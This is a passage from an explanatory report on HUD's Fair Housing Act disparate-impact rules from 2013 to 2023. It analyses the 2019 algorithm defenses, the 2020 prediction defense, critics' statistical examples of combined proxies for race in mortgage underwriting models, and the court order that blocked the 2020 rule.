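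The lenders have a better argument about the first step. HUD had always required proof that the practice caused the disparity, but it said little about what that proof should contain. The Court told judges to look for the proof early, which can end a case while the lender's model and data are still confidential. The harm to plaintiffs depends heavily on where they sue.

The 2013 rule covered underwriting models without exemptions and left it to the lender to justify them, so it doesn't fit the claim by Kumar and colleagues that HUD had written "narrow rules" for disparate-impact cases. The language that made cases harder to start came from the Supreme Court, so it applied regardless of what HUD's regulation said.

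HUD left its rule unchanged after the decision. Its public guidance later included a 2016 document titled *Proving Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases After Inclusive Communities*, which it has since withdrawn, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2026). In June 2018, under a new administration, HUD asked the public what changes, if any, the Supreme Court's decision required to the 2013 rule.

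## HUD's 2019 proposal to protect lenders' models

HUD's request for comments in June 2018 followed a year of complaints about the 2013 rule. In May 2017, under two executive orders on cutting regulation, the department had asked the public which rules were outdated or too burdensome. The law firm Orrick (2017) reported that the American Bankers Association and state bankers' associations from all 50 states named the 2013 rule, calling it "outdated and legally wrong". In October 2017, a Treasury Department report on asset management and insurance recommended that HUD reconsider how it applied the rule, especially to insurers.

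The 2018 notice drew 1,923 comments, which HUD (2019) summarized when it proposed a new rule. Real estate firms, creditors and property insurers asked for exemptions for underwriting, risk-based pricing and insurance. They argued that underwriting has nothing to do with protected characteristics, that the 2013 rule distorted risk-based prices, and that the threat of lawsuits could reduce the supply of credit and insurance. Other commenters replied that only Congress can make exceptions to the Act, and that courts since 2015 had relied on HUD's rule and the Supreme Court's decision together. HUD had refused insurers a safe harbor in 2016 because it thought it "practically impossible" to define one precisely enough to avoid case-by-case disputes.

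HUD published the proposal on August 19, 2019, and gave the public until October 18 to comment. Its main stated purpose was to bring the regulation closer to the 2015 decision. It did so by adding requirements for plaintiffs and, for the first time, defenses specifically for algorithms.

### Five things to allege

Under the proposal, a plaintiff would have to state facts in the complaint that plausibly support each of these points:

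1. The practice is "arbitrary, artificial, and unnecessary" to achieve a valid interest, which could be profit.
2. A "robust causal link" connects the practice to a disparate impact and shows that the practice is its direct cause.
3. The disparity harms members of a protected class.
4. The disparity is significant.
5. The plaintiff's own injury is directly linked to the disparate impact.

HUD would have to meet the same test when it brought a charge. The proposal also dropped the phrase "predictably will cause," which had provided the best argument for challenging a new model before it rejected anyone.

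The first requirement was the biggest change. The 2013 rule made the lender justify its practice, whereas the proposal made the applicant begin by alleging that no justification existed. HUD recognized that plaintiffs often would not know what justification a defendant would offer, and said they could then allege that the practice "advances no obvious legitimate objective". That would help someone challenging a pet rule with no apparent purpose, but an underwriting model has an obvious purpose, to predict default. The applicant would therefore need facts suggesting that the model was arbitrary and unnecessary before she could demand any of the lender's records.

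The Mortgage Bankers Association, the main trade group for mortgage lenders, thought this was manageable. In *HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2019), it pointed out that judges draw inferences in the plaintiff's favor at this stage, and that a plaintiff who researched the policy would learn whether the rest of the industry had adopted it. But if most of the industry uses a model, that research would mainly produce evidence for the lender.

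HUD also wrote that a plaintiff challenging a program as a whole would have to explain how the program itself, rather than one element of it, caused the disparity. It cited *Frederick v. Wells Fargo Home Mortgage*, a 2016 appeal over a denied mortgage, as an example of a plaintiff failing to identify a specific policy. Under the 2013 rule, it was easier to challenge a decision process whose parts nobody can separate.

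If a case got past this stage, the plaintiff would have to prove the last four points. The lender would only have to produce evidence that its model advanced a valid interest, and would no longer have to prove the model necessary. The plaintiff would then have to prove that an alternative was equally effective and did not impose "materially greater costs" on the lender. For this, HUD cited *Wards Cove*, the employment decision whose standard it had declined to adopt in 2013. In the earlier example of two models, the eight extra defaults might have been enough to rule out the alternative.

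### Three defenses for a model

If a plaintiff blamed a discriminatory effect on a model, "such as a risk assessment algorithm", the defendant would have three further defenses, any one of which would defeat the claim. HUD said defendants could raise them in a motion to dismiss or, if they relied on evidence from outside the complaint, in a motion for summary judgment.

Under the first defense, which concerned the model's inputs, the defendant would disclose the material factors and show that none relied in any material part on "substitutes or close proxies" for a protected class. The defendant would also show that the model predicted credit risk or served a similar valid objective. HUD imagined a defendant breaking the model down "piece-by-piece" and showing that no factor could have caused the disparity. The plaintiff could respond by showing a flaw in that analysis.

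The second defense covered models from outside suppliers. A "recognized third party that determines industry standards" had to produce, maintain or distribute the model. The defendant must not have chosen the inputs or methods and had to use the model as the supplier intended. The defendant would not have to show that the model was accurate or that its inputs were free of proxies. HUD said a plaintiff could respond that she was challenging the defendant's "unique use or misuse" of the model.

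The third defense required a neutral outside expert to have analyzed the model and found that it was empirically derived, statistically sound and accurate, and used no close proxies. The plaintiff could dispute the expert's neutrality or the completeness of the analysis.

None of the defenses required the lender to report how many people in each group its model rejected, or to consider whether another model would reject fewer. Under the 2013 rule, those were the first and third steps of a disparate-impact case.

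### Who could still be sued

Suppose a lender sends every mortgage application through Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter and adds no requirements of its own. A rejected applicant claims the software turns down too many Black borrowers.

The second defense would probably end her case against the lender, regardless of the size of the racial gap. Fannie Mae sets the standards for the loans it buys, the lender has no control over the software's inputs, and lenders ordinarily follow the software's recommendation. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog, predicted that the defense would apply to lenders that used Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's underwriting systems.

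The other two defenses would take more work. The lender could provide Fannie Mae's published list of risk factors, none of which looks like a stand-in for race, but it would need Fannie Mae's data to show that the model predicts default. An outside expert would also need Fannie Mae's cooperation. A lender that built its own model would hold all the evidence but could not use the second defense.

If the lender required a higher credit score than Fannie Mae did, the applicant could still challenge that overlay as the lender's own choice. She might also have a claim if the lender automatically rejected every application that the software referred to a human underwriter, since the lender would arguably not be using the system as intended.

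She could also sue Fannie Mae as a purchaser of mortgages. Fannie Mae could not use the second defense for software it produces itself, but it could use the first or the third. The case would then depend on whether any single input was a close proxy for race.

A claim against a company that sells credit scores would be harder, because it neither makes nor buys loans. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cited a 2019 ruling by a federal judge in Connecticut that a company could be liable for the criminal-record screening tool it supplied to a landlord. But the EFF called the case law on suppliers "sparse" and warned that courts would have to decide whether the Act covered a supplier before considering whether its algorithm discriminated.

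### The case for the defenses

HUD treated models separately because cases about them are complicated and it thought the parties needed more guidance. It also argued that a lender may not know why a supplier chose particular factors, or even what the factors are, and so may be unable to defend a model that has a good rationale. Its final reason was that a successful suit against one lender would stop only that lender from using the model, while a suit against the developer could fix the problem across the industry.

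The last argument is a good one for Desktop Underwriter. One company controls it, thousands of lenders rely on it, and the Act plainly covers that company. A small lender that lost a lawsuit over the software could not rewrite it. The argument is weaker for credit scores and tenant-screening tools, whose developers the Act may not cover.

The Mortgage Bankers Association also objected to making lenders answer for standards they do not set. Most mortgage lenders expect to sell their loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, or to have a federal agency insure or guarantee them. The association argued that these arrangements give borrowers lower rates and long-term fixed-rate loans, and that lenders should not have to investigate the effects of every requirement attached to them. It did not discuss the three algorithm defenses, but supported the proposal's general defense for any defendant whose discretion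 a third party "materially limited". The proposal gave laws and binding government requirements as examples of such limits. The Federal Housing Administration's rules would fit easily, but a contract with Fannie Mae might not, so a lender using Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter would have been safer with the algorithm defense.

The association also wrote that federal bank examiners were still using HUD's 2013 standard, even though private plaintiffs had to meet the Supreme Court's limits. A stricter regulation would therefore have changed routine bank examinations as well as lawsuits, which gave the association another practical reason to want one.

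HUD also called models "an invaluable tool" for extending credit to underserved communities. It cited no evidence for this, although some existed. Opponents of the proposal cited a study by Bartlett and colleagues that found less discrimination in algorithmic mortgage pricing than in face-to-face lending, though the algorithms still charged Black and Latino borrowers more.

Consumer Finance Monitor liked the first and third defenses because a lender would need to show only that the model as a whole was predictive, without justifying each variable. It thought the proposal put the focus "where it should be", on whether a model directly discriminates and whether it predicts risk. Three banking and housing finance groups also supported the proposal and suggested some changes, according to *American Bankers Association, Consumer Bankers Association, and Housing Policy Council Joint Comments* (2019)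 by K&L Gates, the law firm that drafted their comment.

### Twenty-five weak inputs

A simple calculation shows that a model can be responsible for a racial disparity even if no single input is a close proxy for race. The first and third defenses are based on the opposite assumption.

Suppose a model has 25 yes/no inputs, such as whether the applicant has had a credit card for five years. Each is true for 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The groups are the same size, and the inputs are independent within each group. Guessing "A" whenever a given input is yes would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The correlation between each input and the group is only 0.2, so few people would call any single input a close proxy.

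Now count the yeses. Members of group A average 15 and members of group B average 10, and in both groups the count typically varies by two or three. Someone who guesses "A" whenever there are at least 13 yeses will identify a member of group A correctly with probability

P = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25−k), for k from 13 to 25, or about 0.85.

The calculation for group B gives the same answer. Together, the 25 inputs are a close proxy, although no single input is. Five inputs would be right 68% of the time and 101 inputs about 98%.

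This can affect a lender's decisions even if the lender doesn't guess anyone's group. If each yes modestly reduces the risk of default and the lender approves everyone with at least ten yeses, it will approve about 99% of group A and 58% of group B. The lender could win under HUD's first defense by listing the 25 inputs and showing that each was only weakly related to group membership and that the total predicted default.

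Real credit inputs are often correlated. A borrower with late payments, for example, is also more likely to have debts in collection. As a result, 25 real inputs contain less separate information than 25 independent ones, and the combined proxy would be weaker. But many models use more than 25 inputs. If each input were true for 55% of one group and 45% of the other, about 100 of them would be needed to reach 85% accuracy.

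Each input in that second version would also pass the four-fifths rule on its own. Under this rule of thumb from employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate suggests a disparate impact. An input that is true for 45% of one group and 55% of the other has a ratio of 82%. Moore, Mathewson, Bradley and colleagues (2019) warned HUD about this possibility in *HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard*. They were computer scientists, social scientists and legal scholars, several of them at the Santa Fe Institute, and they wrote that HUD's piece-by-piece method reflected "a fundamental misunderstanding about how algorithms work".

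Other critics also argued that several variables together can be a strong proxy for race even when none is especially strong by itself. EFF offered an analogy. Many birds are flightless and many live in Antarctica, but a flightless bird in Antarctica is a penguin. In a joint comment, *Reconsideration of HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2019), the Center for Democracy & Technology, Upturn, EFF and other groups and researchers noted that a surname and a ZIP code together can indicate race better than either alone, which is the basis of the CFPB's method for estimating borrowers' race. They also cited research on a predictive policing model whose variables combined in this way to form a strong proxy for race.

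The 25-input example shows what a set of inputs can reveal, but a particular model might weight them in a way that reveals much less. Moore and colleagues expected lenders to raise this objection, and answered that nobody could check it without access to the model, or at least the ability to run invented applicants through it and see its outputs.

A disparity can also arise without any proxy, even a combined one. The joint comment cited the Federal Reserve's 2007 study of credit scores, which found large gaps between groups but no proxies for race among the inputs. *Comments to the Department of Housing and Urban Development on Disparate Impact* (Rieke, Koepke and Janardan, 2019), written for the technology and civil rights group Upturn, added that the study found the length of a credit history to be a proxy for age. That finding shows how an ordinary input can stand in for a personal characteristic,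 but it would not have defeated HUD's first defense, because the Fair Housing Act does not cover age.

The proposal's wording might have helped plaintiffs more than its critics expected. In the preamble, HUD wrote that a plaintiff could defeat the first defense by showing that a factor was "correlated with a protected class". All 25 inputs in the example are correlated with group membership, so under this reading the lender would lose the defense, as would almost any lender that used credit histories. The proposed regulation itself, however, referred to "close proxies" without defining them. Rieke and colleagues predicted that judges would have to settle statistical questions on which experts disagreed. Consumer Finance Monitor, writing from the lenders' side, also called for HUD to clarify the term.

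### Outside suppliers, neutral experts and secrecy

Critics thought the second defense would discourage lenders from testing the models they bought. EFF noted that it would protect even a lender that knew its model was discriminating. Under the existing rule, a lender had reason to ask its supplier for test results. Rieke and colleagues reported that FICO and other prominent suppliers agreed to indemnify their customers against certain legal costs, because lenders were ultimately responsible for obeying discrimination law. These agreements already answered part of the lenders' complaint about control, since a lender liable for a score it had not designed could pass those costs to the company that designed it.

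Moore and colleagues were also concerned about many lenders using the same algorithm. An applicant rejected by one lender is then likely to be rejected by the next, and the second defense might protect all of those lenders from liability. HUD's answer was that plaintiffs could sue the developer instead. In the mortgage market, the developer would be Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. Suing either is legally possible, but it could then use the first or third defense.

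The third defense relied on expert validation, which critics doubted proved much. A model can predict default accurately while reproducing the effects of past discrimination, because the data also reflect those effects. Accuracy also varies by region, and Moore and colleagues observed that a model could meet a statistical definition of fairness in the Midwest but fail it in the South. The joint comment objected that there was no general standard for calling a model "statistically sound".

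Regulation B provided something close to a standard for credit scores. It defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system in terms much like HUD's. But Rieke and colleagues pointed out that meeting the definition gives a lender only limited permission to consider an applicant's age. Under HUD's proposal, similar findings, together with the check for proxies, would have been a complete defense to a disparate-impact claim.

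Secrecy made each of these problems worse for plaintiffs. EPIC, a privacy research group, accepted that suing a developer might do more good than suing one of its customers, but observed that an applicant has no way to know which algorithm a lender used. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2019) proposed that a defendant using the second or third defense should have to give the plaintiff the model's factors, logic and weights. For the first defense, it asked HUD to require the piece-by-piece analysis that the proposal only allowed. Disclosing the weights would have met some of the objections, since a plaintiff could then test whether factors acted as proxies in combination. She would still have had to overcome the second defense, which did not depend on the model's inputs.

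In *Reconsideration of HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2019), New America's Open Technology Institute objected more broadly that HUD's defenses would give lenders near-immunity for the kind of discrimination that algorithms are most likely to produce. Deliberately training a model on discriminatory data would remain illegal as intentional discrimination, but the institute thought models were much more likely to discriminate because of carelessness or biased historical data.

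Twenty-two state attorneys general opposed the whole proposal, arguing that it would "render disparate impact liability a dead letter". Federal Trade Commissioner Rohit Chopra also opposed it, as reported in Orrick's *22 AGs and FTC Commissioner Chopra oppose HUD's disparate impact proposal* (2019). HUD had tried to preempt such criticism of the model defenses by writing that they were "not intended to provide a special exemption" for users of algorithms. Moore and colleagues replied that the second defense would do exactly that. Consumer Finance Monitor, which favored the proposal, also expected it to "make it difficult for plaintiffs" to challenge models.

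Kumar and colleagues gave "narrow rules" as a reason for leaving out mortgages, and that phrase would fairly describe this proposal. But a proposed rule is not binding, and the 2013 test remained in force while HUD considered the comments.

By July 2020, the mortgage industry had changed its mind about the proposal. In a letter to HUD Secretary Ben Carson, the Mortgage Bankers Association (2020) still praised the effort to match HUD's rules to the Supreme Court's decision but no longer urged him to finish the revision. *Top-Ranked Lenders Voice Disapproval to Revisions of Disparate Impact* (Volkova, 2020) reports that several mortgage trade groups asked HUD to withdraw it. HUD still issued a final rule that year, but without the three algorithm defenses.

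## The 2020 rule and the court order that stopped it

HUD published its final rule on September 24, 2020, and set it to take effect on October 26. It had received 45,758 comments on the proposal, and critics of the three algorithm defenses had largely persuaded it. HUD dropped all three, conceding that they "would likely have been unnecessarily broad in their effect". It also thought it "premature" to write rules specifically for algorithms while the law on them was still developing. Instead it added a defense, absent from the proposal, for any practice meant to predict an outcome. HUD kept most of the other changes it had proposed in 2019.

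### The final test

| Stage | 2013 rule | 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | No special list of allegations | The plaintiff states facts showing that the practice is "arbitrary, artificial, and unnecessary" to a valid interest, and facts supporting everything in step one |
| Step one | The plaintiff proves that the practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect | The plaintiff proves a disproportionate effect on a protected group, a "robust causal link" to the practice, a significant disparity, and a direct relation between the practice and her own injury |
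| Step two | The lender proves that the practice is necessary to a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest | The lender produces evidence that the practice advances a valid interest, such as profit |
| Step three | The plaintiff proves that a less discriminatory practice could serve that interest | The plaintiff proves that the interest is not valid, or that a less discriminatory practice would serve it equally well without "materially greater costs" or other material burdens |

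The complaint would have been the hardest part of challenging a model. Brookings' *Algorithms and housing discrimination* pointed out that proving a robust causal link can require knowledge of how an algorithm works internally. Plaintiffs seldom have that knowledge at the start of a case.

HUD said the 2013 rule had "inappropriately required" defendants to prove at step two that a practice was necessary. HUD relied on *Wards Cove*, reasoning that Congress had overridden that decision for employment but not for housing. This is hard to reconcile with Justice Kennedy's statement in 2015 that defendants may keep a policy "if they can prove it is necessary".

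Step three also had a drafting problem. National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint* (2020), filed in one of the lawsuits against the rule, argued that a plaintiff might never get to propose an alternative. As printed, the regulation returned the burden to the plaintiff only if the lender rebutted the points in step one, and did not mention a lender that showed a valid interest. This was probably a cross-reference error, because in HUD's own explanation the plaintiff responds to the lender's interest by proposing an alternative.

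Civil rights groups also objected to requiring the plaintiff to prove that a better practice "exists". In a joint comment that Americans for Financial Reform (2021) published, they argued that this would give lenders a reason not to look for one. However, HUD had rejected a suggestion that the alternative must already be in use at a similar business, so a model built by the plaintiff's expert might well have counted.

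The final rule also narrowed the protection for defendants who were following someone else's requirements. The proposal would have covered anyone whose discretion a third party "materially limited". The final version covered practices "reasonably necessary to comply with a third-party requirement", such as a law, a court order or binding government guidance. Brookings called this an "it's not my fault" excuse. HUD requires lenders to run applications for Federal Housing Administration insurance through its TOTAL scorecard, so a lender could have used the defense for that step. A lender using Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter would have had more difficulty, because HUD wrote that the third party must have "legally mandated" the practice, and lenders sell loans to Fannie Mae by choice. The final rule also dropped the proposed defense for models from recognized outside suppliers, which would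 have suited that lender best.

The rule also limited remedies. When liability rested only on a discriminatory effect, remedies were to focus on ending or reforming the practice. In its own administrative cases, HUD would seek an order changing the lender's conduct and compensation for any proven financial loss. It would seek civil penalties only if a court or judge had found within the previous five years that the defendant had committed another kind of housing discrimination, which in practice meant intentional discrimination. The proposed rule would have restricted what administrative judges could award, but the final rule restricted only what HUD would request.

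### HUD's lending example

To use the prediction defense, a lender had to show that its practice was intended to predict an outcome and that the lender had a valid interest in the prediction. It also had to show that the predicted outcome "does not or would not have a disparate impact" on a protected group compared with similarly situated people outside it. The plaintiff could defeat the defense by showing that a less discriminatory alternative "would result in the same outcome" without materially greater costs or burdens.

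The wording is obscure, because a default does not normally have a disparate impact. HUD explained it with a lending example. Suppose a plaintiff says that a lender rejects too many members of a protected group. HUD reasoned that if the lender is holding them to an unnecessarily strict standard, the members it approves must be unusually safe borrowers and should default less often than other borrowers. If they default at least as often, by this reasoning, the standard was not too strict. Economists call this an outcome test.

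In the earlier example of two models, the lender's current model approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, and 3.0% of its borrowers default. Suppose the default rate is the same in both groups, with 192 defaults among 6,400 white borrowers and 36 among 1,200 Black borrowers. On HUD's reasoning, the model was not too strict with Black applicants, although it rejected them twice as often as white applicants. The lender might still have trouble proving that the underlying rates are equal, because with so few defaults, chance would typically move the gap between the two rates by about half a percentage point. But if the court accepts the figures, the lender wins unless the plaintiff can rely on her alternative model.

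### Would eight defaults be a material cost?

The plaintiff's alternative model approves 120 more Black applicants and 120 fewer white applicants, with eight more defaults. To defeat the prediction defense, she would have had to show that her model led to the "same outcome", a phrase HUD did not define. If the phrase meant the same number of defaults, she would have lost. She could have argued that a difference of eight defaults is well within the range of chance, but that would not have proved that there was no difference, and she had the burden of proof.

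She would also have had to address whether the cost to the lender was material. At the price assumed earlier, the eight defaults cost the lender $400,000. If the lender earns $2,000 on each of its 7,600 loans (also invented), $400,000 is 2.6% of its profit. HUD refused to define "material", calling it a question for the court in each case. It wrote that the cost had to be "something more than a mere inconvenience", that an immaterial drop in profits would not protect a lender, and that a court could consider how much harm the disparity was causing. The plaintiff would compare 2.6% of profit with 120 Black families who could buy homes, and the lender would answer that $400,000 is more than an inconvenience.

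A judge could reasonably decide the cost question either way. It is also unclear who would have had to prove the cost. The regulation put that burden on the plaintiff, but HUD's explanation said the lender had to rebut her alternative if it wanted to argue that the cost was too high. The plaintiff's bigger problem was that step three required an equally effective alternative, even without the prediction defense, and hers led to more defaults.

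HUD also left open how to decide whether an alternative is less discriminatory, after commenters warned that the answer can depend on whether one counts approvals or denials. If the lender lowered its cut-off score, approvals might rise from 80% to 90% for white applicants and from 60% to 75% for Black applicants. The disparity in approvals would shrink, because the Black approval rate would rise from 75% of the white rate to 83%. But the disparity in denials would grow, because Black applicants would go from being twice as likely as white applicants to be denied (40% compared with 20%) to two and a half times as likely (25% compared with 10%). The plaintiff's alternative model narrows the gap on both measures, but many simpler changes to a model would not.

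### What equal default rates can show

Pinto, Peter and Pollock (2019), of the AEI Housing Center and the R Street Institute, had recommended a similar defense in their comment on the proposal, *HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard*. They argued that the purpose of underwriting is to predict and control defaults. In their view, if two groups default at the same rate after adjusting for risk factors such as credit scores, the underwriting worked and the difference in approvals was fair. If the protected group defaults more often, the lender was easier on it. Only a lower default rate for that group would call for further investigation.

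They tried this on about 157,000 home purchase loans from 2015 that the Federal Housing Administration insured. At some point, 11.7% of the Black and Hispanic borrowers fell at least 60 days behind, compared with 7.4% of the white borrowers. Adjusting for risk brought the rates closer, to 10.9% and 7.7%. They concluded that the program as a whole showed no sign of discrimination, although individual lenders might still have discriminated.

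The approach has some advantages. It uses what borrowers actually did and measures something the lender legitimately cares about. It also avoids the main flaw of the 2019 defense based on a model's inputs, because a lender could not win by showing that each of 25 inputs was harmless on its own. Evidence that a lender's Black borrowers defaulted much less often than its white borrowers would also help a plaintiff.

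But HUD's test covers only people who got loans. The National Fair Housing Alliance gave the example of a lender that refuses anyone with an arrest record. In a hypothetical case, two groups each have 1,000 applicants, all otherwise qualified, with a 3% risk of default whether or not they have a record. If 5% of group A and 20% of group B have records, the lender approves 950 members of group A and 800 of group B, and both sets of borrowers default at 3%. The lender passes the test, although it has rejected 200 members of group B over arrest records that don't predict default. The plaintiff could propose dropping the arrest question, but to prove that the outcome would be the same, she would need to know how the rejected applicants would have repaid, and the lender has no data on that.

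Average default rates can also hide a stricter standard. Suppose a lender accepts borrowers with up to a 6% risk of default in most places, but only up to 2% in the neighborhoods where group B lives. It approves 800 members of group A with a 1% risk, 200 members of group A with a 6% risk, and 500 members of group B with a 2% risk. Both groups have an average default rate of 2%, yet a member of group B with a 3% risk cannot get a loan and a member of group A with a 6% risk can. Adjusting for risk would not reveal this, since the members of each group default as often as their risk factors predict. HUD's reasoning is valid only if the groups have a similar mix of safe and risky applicants.

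A model can be right about a group on average but too imprecise to tell its safer members from its riskier ones. Take 100 applicants, half with a 2% risk of default and half with a 10% risk, and a lender whose limit is 5%. If they have long credit histories, the model can separate them, and the lender approves the 50 safer ones. If their histories are short, the model may assign all 100 a risk of 6%, which is correct on average, but the lender then rejects everyone. When this happens more often in one group, more of its creditworthy members are rejected, and the default rates of approved borrowers don't reveal it. A lender could reduce the problem by collecting better information, such as the rent payments that Fannie Mae's software now counts, but under the 2020 rule it could have argued that the cost of doing so was material.

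Small samples are another problem. Pinto and colleagues would have cleared a lender unless its results showed a difference that was statistically significant at the 90% confidence level. In their simulation, 11.7% of a lender's Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted. If the lender had made 100 loans, the test would flag it only if the risk-adjusted default rate for its white borrowers reached 20%. With 1,000 loans, the rate would have to reach 13.5%. The median lender in their data had made 133 loans, so many lenders could have passed despite a worrying pattern. HUD did not adopt this threshold, and its rule required the defendant to demonstrate the defense, so a court might instead have counted the uncertainty against a small lender.

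A rejected applicant would also have had no way to check the defense before suing. HMDA data show how often many lenders deny applicants of each race, but no comparable data on defaults are public. Even the lender might have had to wait for the evidence, because few mortgages default in their first years. A lender using a new model would presumably have offered a forecast of defaults, relying on the words "would not have" in the regulation.

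The Alliance pointed to a 1972 employment case in which a federal court in Pennsylvania rejected similar reasoning. The employer argued that it must have been more lenient with Black applicants because those it accepted had more negative factors in their records than the white applicants it accepted. An appeals court later vacated part of the order on other appeals in the case. The Alliance also complained that HUD's defense was broader than the ones it replaced. It was not limited to models and could have covered a bank that told loan officers to reject anyone who seemed too "suspicious" to repay.

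Lawyers on the lenders' side also valued the new defense. Consumer Finance Monitor (2020) compared it with the algorithm defenses and called it "just as useful and perhaps easier for a defendant to prove." New America's *HUD's New Rule Paves the Way for Rampant Algorithmic Discrimination in Housing* likewise described it as a replacement that still covered algorithms. It was weaker in one respect, because a lender could not use it to get a case dismissed at the start. A lender could reasonably offer equal default rates as evidence. But treating them as a complete defense would have let the lender win a case about applicants it rejected by using data about those it approved.

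### The Massachusetts order

On September 28, four days after HUD published the rule, the Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and Housing Works sued HUD and Secretary Ben Carson in federal court in Massachusetts. Both organizations help victims of housing discrimination. They sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and asked Judge Mark Mastroianni to block the rule while the case continued.

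The plaintiffs argued that the rule was contrary to law, that it was arbitrary, and that HUD had added the prediction defense without giving the public a chance to comment. On October 25, the day before the rule was due to take effect, the judge granted a preliminary injunction. In *Memorandum and Order Regarding Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Mastroianni (2020) addressed only the argument that the rule was arbitrary and found it likely to succeed. The order therefore did not decide whether the Fair Housing Act allows a prediction defense or whether HUD should have asked for comments on it.

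HUD's two main reasons for the rule were that it would match the Supreme Court's 2015 decision and make the law clearer. The judge thought both sides were exaggerating about the first reason. The plaintiffs had claimed that no court supported requiring them to allege that a policy was arbitrary and unnecessary. But the phrase came from the Supreme Court's opinion, and the Eighth Circuit had required something similar in *Ellis v. City of Minneapolis* in 2017.

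Judge Mastroianni knew of no judicial decision containing three other parts of the rule: the prediction defense, the reference to profit in the pleading requirement, and the requirement that an alternative be equally effective without materially greater costs. He wrote that these changes "run the risk of effectively neutering disparate impact liability" and that HUD appeared not to have justified them adequately. He also found that the rule's undefined terms and "perplexing defenses" reduced clarity.

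The criticism is more convincing for the prediction defense than for step three, because HUD cited no case for the prediction defense but could at least cite *Wards Cove* for step three. An agency can sometimes adopt a policy that no court has adopted, but it has to explain why. HUD had presented its rule mainly as a way to carry out the 2015 decision, and that explanation could not support provisions that went beyond the decision.

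The judge also found that the Massachusetts Fair Housing Center would suffer harm that money could not repair. It would have to spend more on preparing cases and give up some claims it could have brought under the 2013 rule. HUD had identified no particular harm from waiting, and the judge thought the 2013 rule "has been and can continue to be workable" for both sides.

The order postponed the entire rule and barred HUD from enforcing any part of it. Lawyers for Civil Rights, which represented the plaintiffs, emphasized in *Victory! Nationwide Injunction Against HUD* that the order applied nationwide. The 2013 test remained in force, as Consumer Finance Monitor told its lending-industry readers in *Massachusetts federal court stays effective date and enjoins enforcement of HUD final* (2020).

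### The other lawsuits

Opponents of the rule had filed two more lawsuits on October 22. The Open Communities Alliance sued in Connecticut. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in California with one of its member organizations and BLDS, a consulting firm that tests lenders' models for disparate impact and looks for less discriminatory alternatives. BLDS said its clients would no longer need this work if they no longer faced lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance was building a similar testing tool and expected fewer companies to use it. Both had an interest in saying so, but their complaint shows how the rule could affect lenders that nobody had sued. The threat of liability gave lenders a reason to pay for tests, and the 2020 rule would have reduced that threat.

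The California complaint also pointed out that HUD's rule would have applied to only one of the two laws covering mortgages, the Fair Housing Act. Claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would have continued under the older approach, so a lender could have faced two different tests for the same rejected application. Even if the 2020 rule had taken effect, a plaintiff alleging racial discrimination by a mortgage model could have avoided it by suing under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

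HUD appealed the Massachusetts order on December 23, 2020. A month later, the new president, Joe Biden, told the department to examine the rule's effects, and in February 2021 HUD dropped the appeal and asked the judge to pause the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Massachusetts Fair Housing Center v. HUD*. The courts in California and Connecticut also paused their cases. No court issued a final judgment on the 2020 rule. The injunction was still in place when HUD formally returned to the 2013 test in March 2023, and the Massachusetts plaintiffs dismissed their suit in February 2024.

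## The older test restored, and researchers set mortgages aside, 2021 to 2024

In a memorandum of January 26, 2021, President Biden told HUD to examine the effects of the 2020 rule and take the steps needed to prevent practices with an unjustified discriminatory effect. The memorandum did not itself change the regulation. A court had already stopped the 2020 rule from taking effect, but to remove it HUD still had to propose a replacement, take comments and answer them, which took until 2023. Until then, the published regulation was one that HUD could not enforce.

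### HUD's reasons for going back

In June 2021, HUD proposed to restore the 2013 test, citing more than 40 years of experience with disparate-impact cases. It now thought the 2020 rule would at best cause confusion and at worst make disparate-impact liability "a practical nullity".

HUD's best argument was that the 2020 rule required too much of a plaintiff's complaint. In 2015, the Supreme Court had used the phrase "heartland" of disparate-impact law for several older cases in which local governments used zoning to keep out apartment buildings. HUD pointed out that the plaintiffs in those cases had no specific facts showing that the policies were arbitrary or unnecessary until the two sides exchanged evidence. Under the 2020 rule, a judge would have dismissed their cases before then. The 2015 case had also reached the Supreme Court after a full trial, and neither side had argued about what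 a complaint should contain.

The proposal restored the words "predictably will cause", so a plaintiff could again challenge a model before it rejected anyone. It also restored the 2013 definition's second kind of discriminatory effect, which the 2020 rule had dropped. A practice has this effect if it "creates, increases, reinforces, or perpetuates segregated housing patterns", even if it treats no group worse than another overall.

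A mortgage model could help keep a city segregated even if it approved Black and white applicants at the same rate. Suppose a lender in a segregated city gives extra points to applicants who buy near their current homes. Of 200 Black applicants, 100 want to buy in mostly Black neighborhoods, where most of them already live, and 100 in mostly white ones. The lender approves 90 of the first 100 and 50 of the second. For 200 white applicants the pattern is reversed, with 90 approvals in white neighborhoods and 50 in Black ones. Black and white applicants both have a 70% approval rate, so comparing the rates would not reveal the effect on segregation.

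### The objections

HUD published the final rule on March 31, 2023, and it took effect on May 1. HUD had received 10,113 comments, less than a quarter as many as on the 2019 proposal. It wrote that it would have restored the 2013 test even if the 2020 rule had been lawful, and that it was not relying on the Massachusetts injunction. Not relying on the injunction made the new rule more secure, because the injunction was only preliminary.

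HUD summarized the objections without naming who made them. Some wanted the regulation to include the Supreme Court's phrase "robust causality". HUD answered that the 2013 test already required proof that a practice caused the disparity, and that the Court had only asked judges to examine this proof carefully. Others wanted plaintiffs to have to plead that a policy was "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary". HUD read those words as shorthand for policies that fail the three-step test, and a court can know whether a policy fails only at the end of a case.

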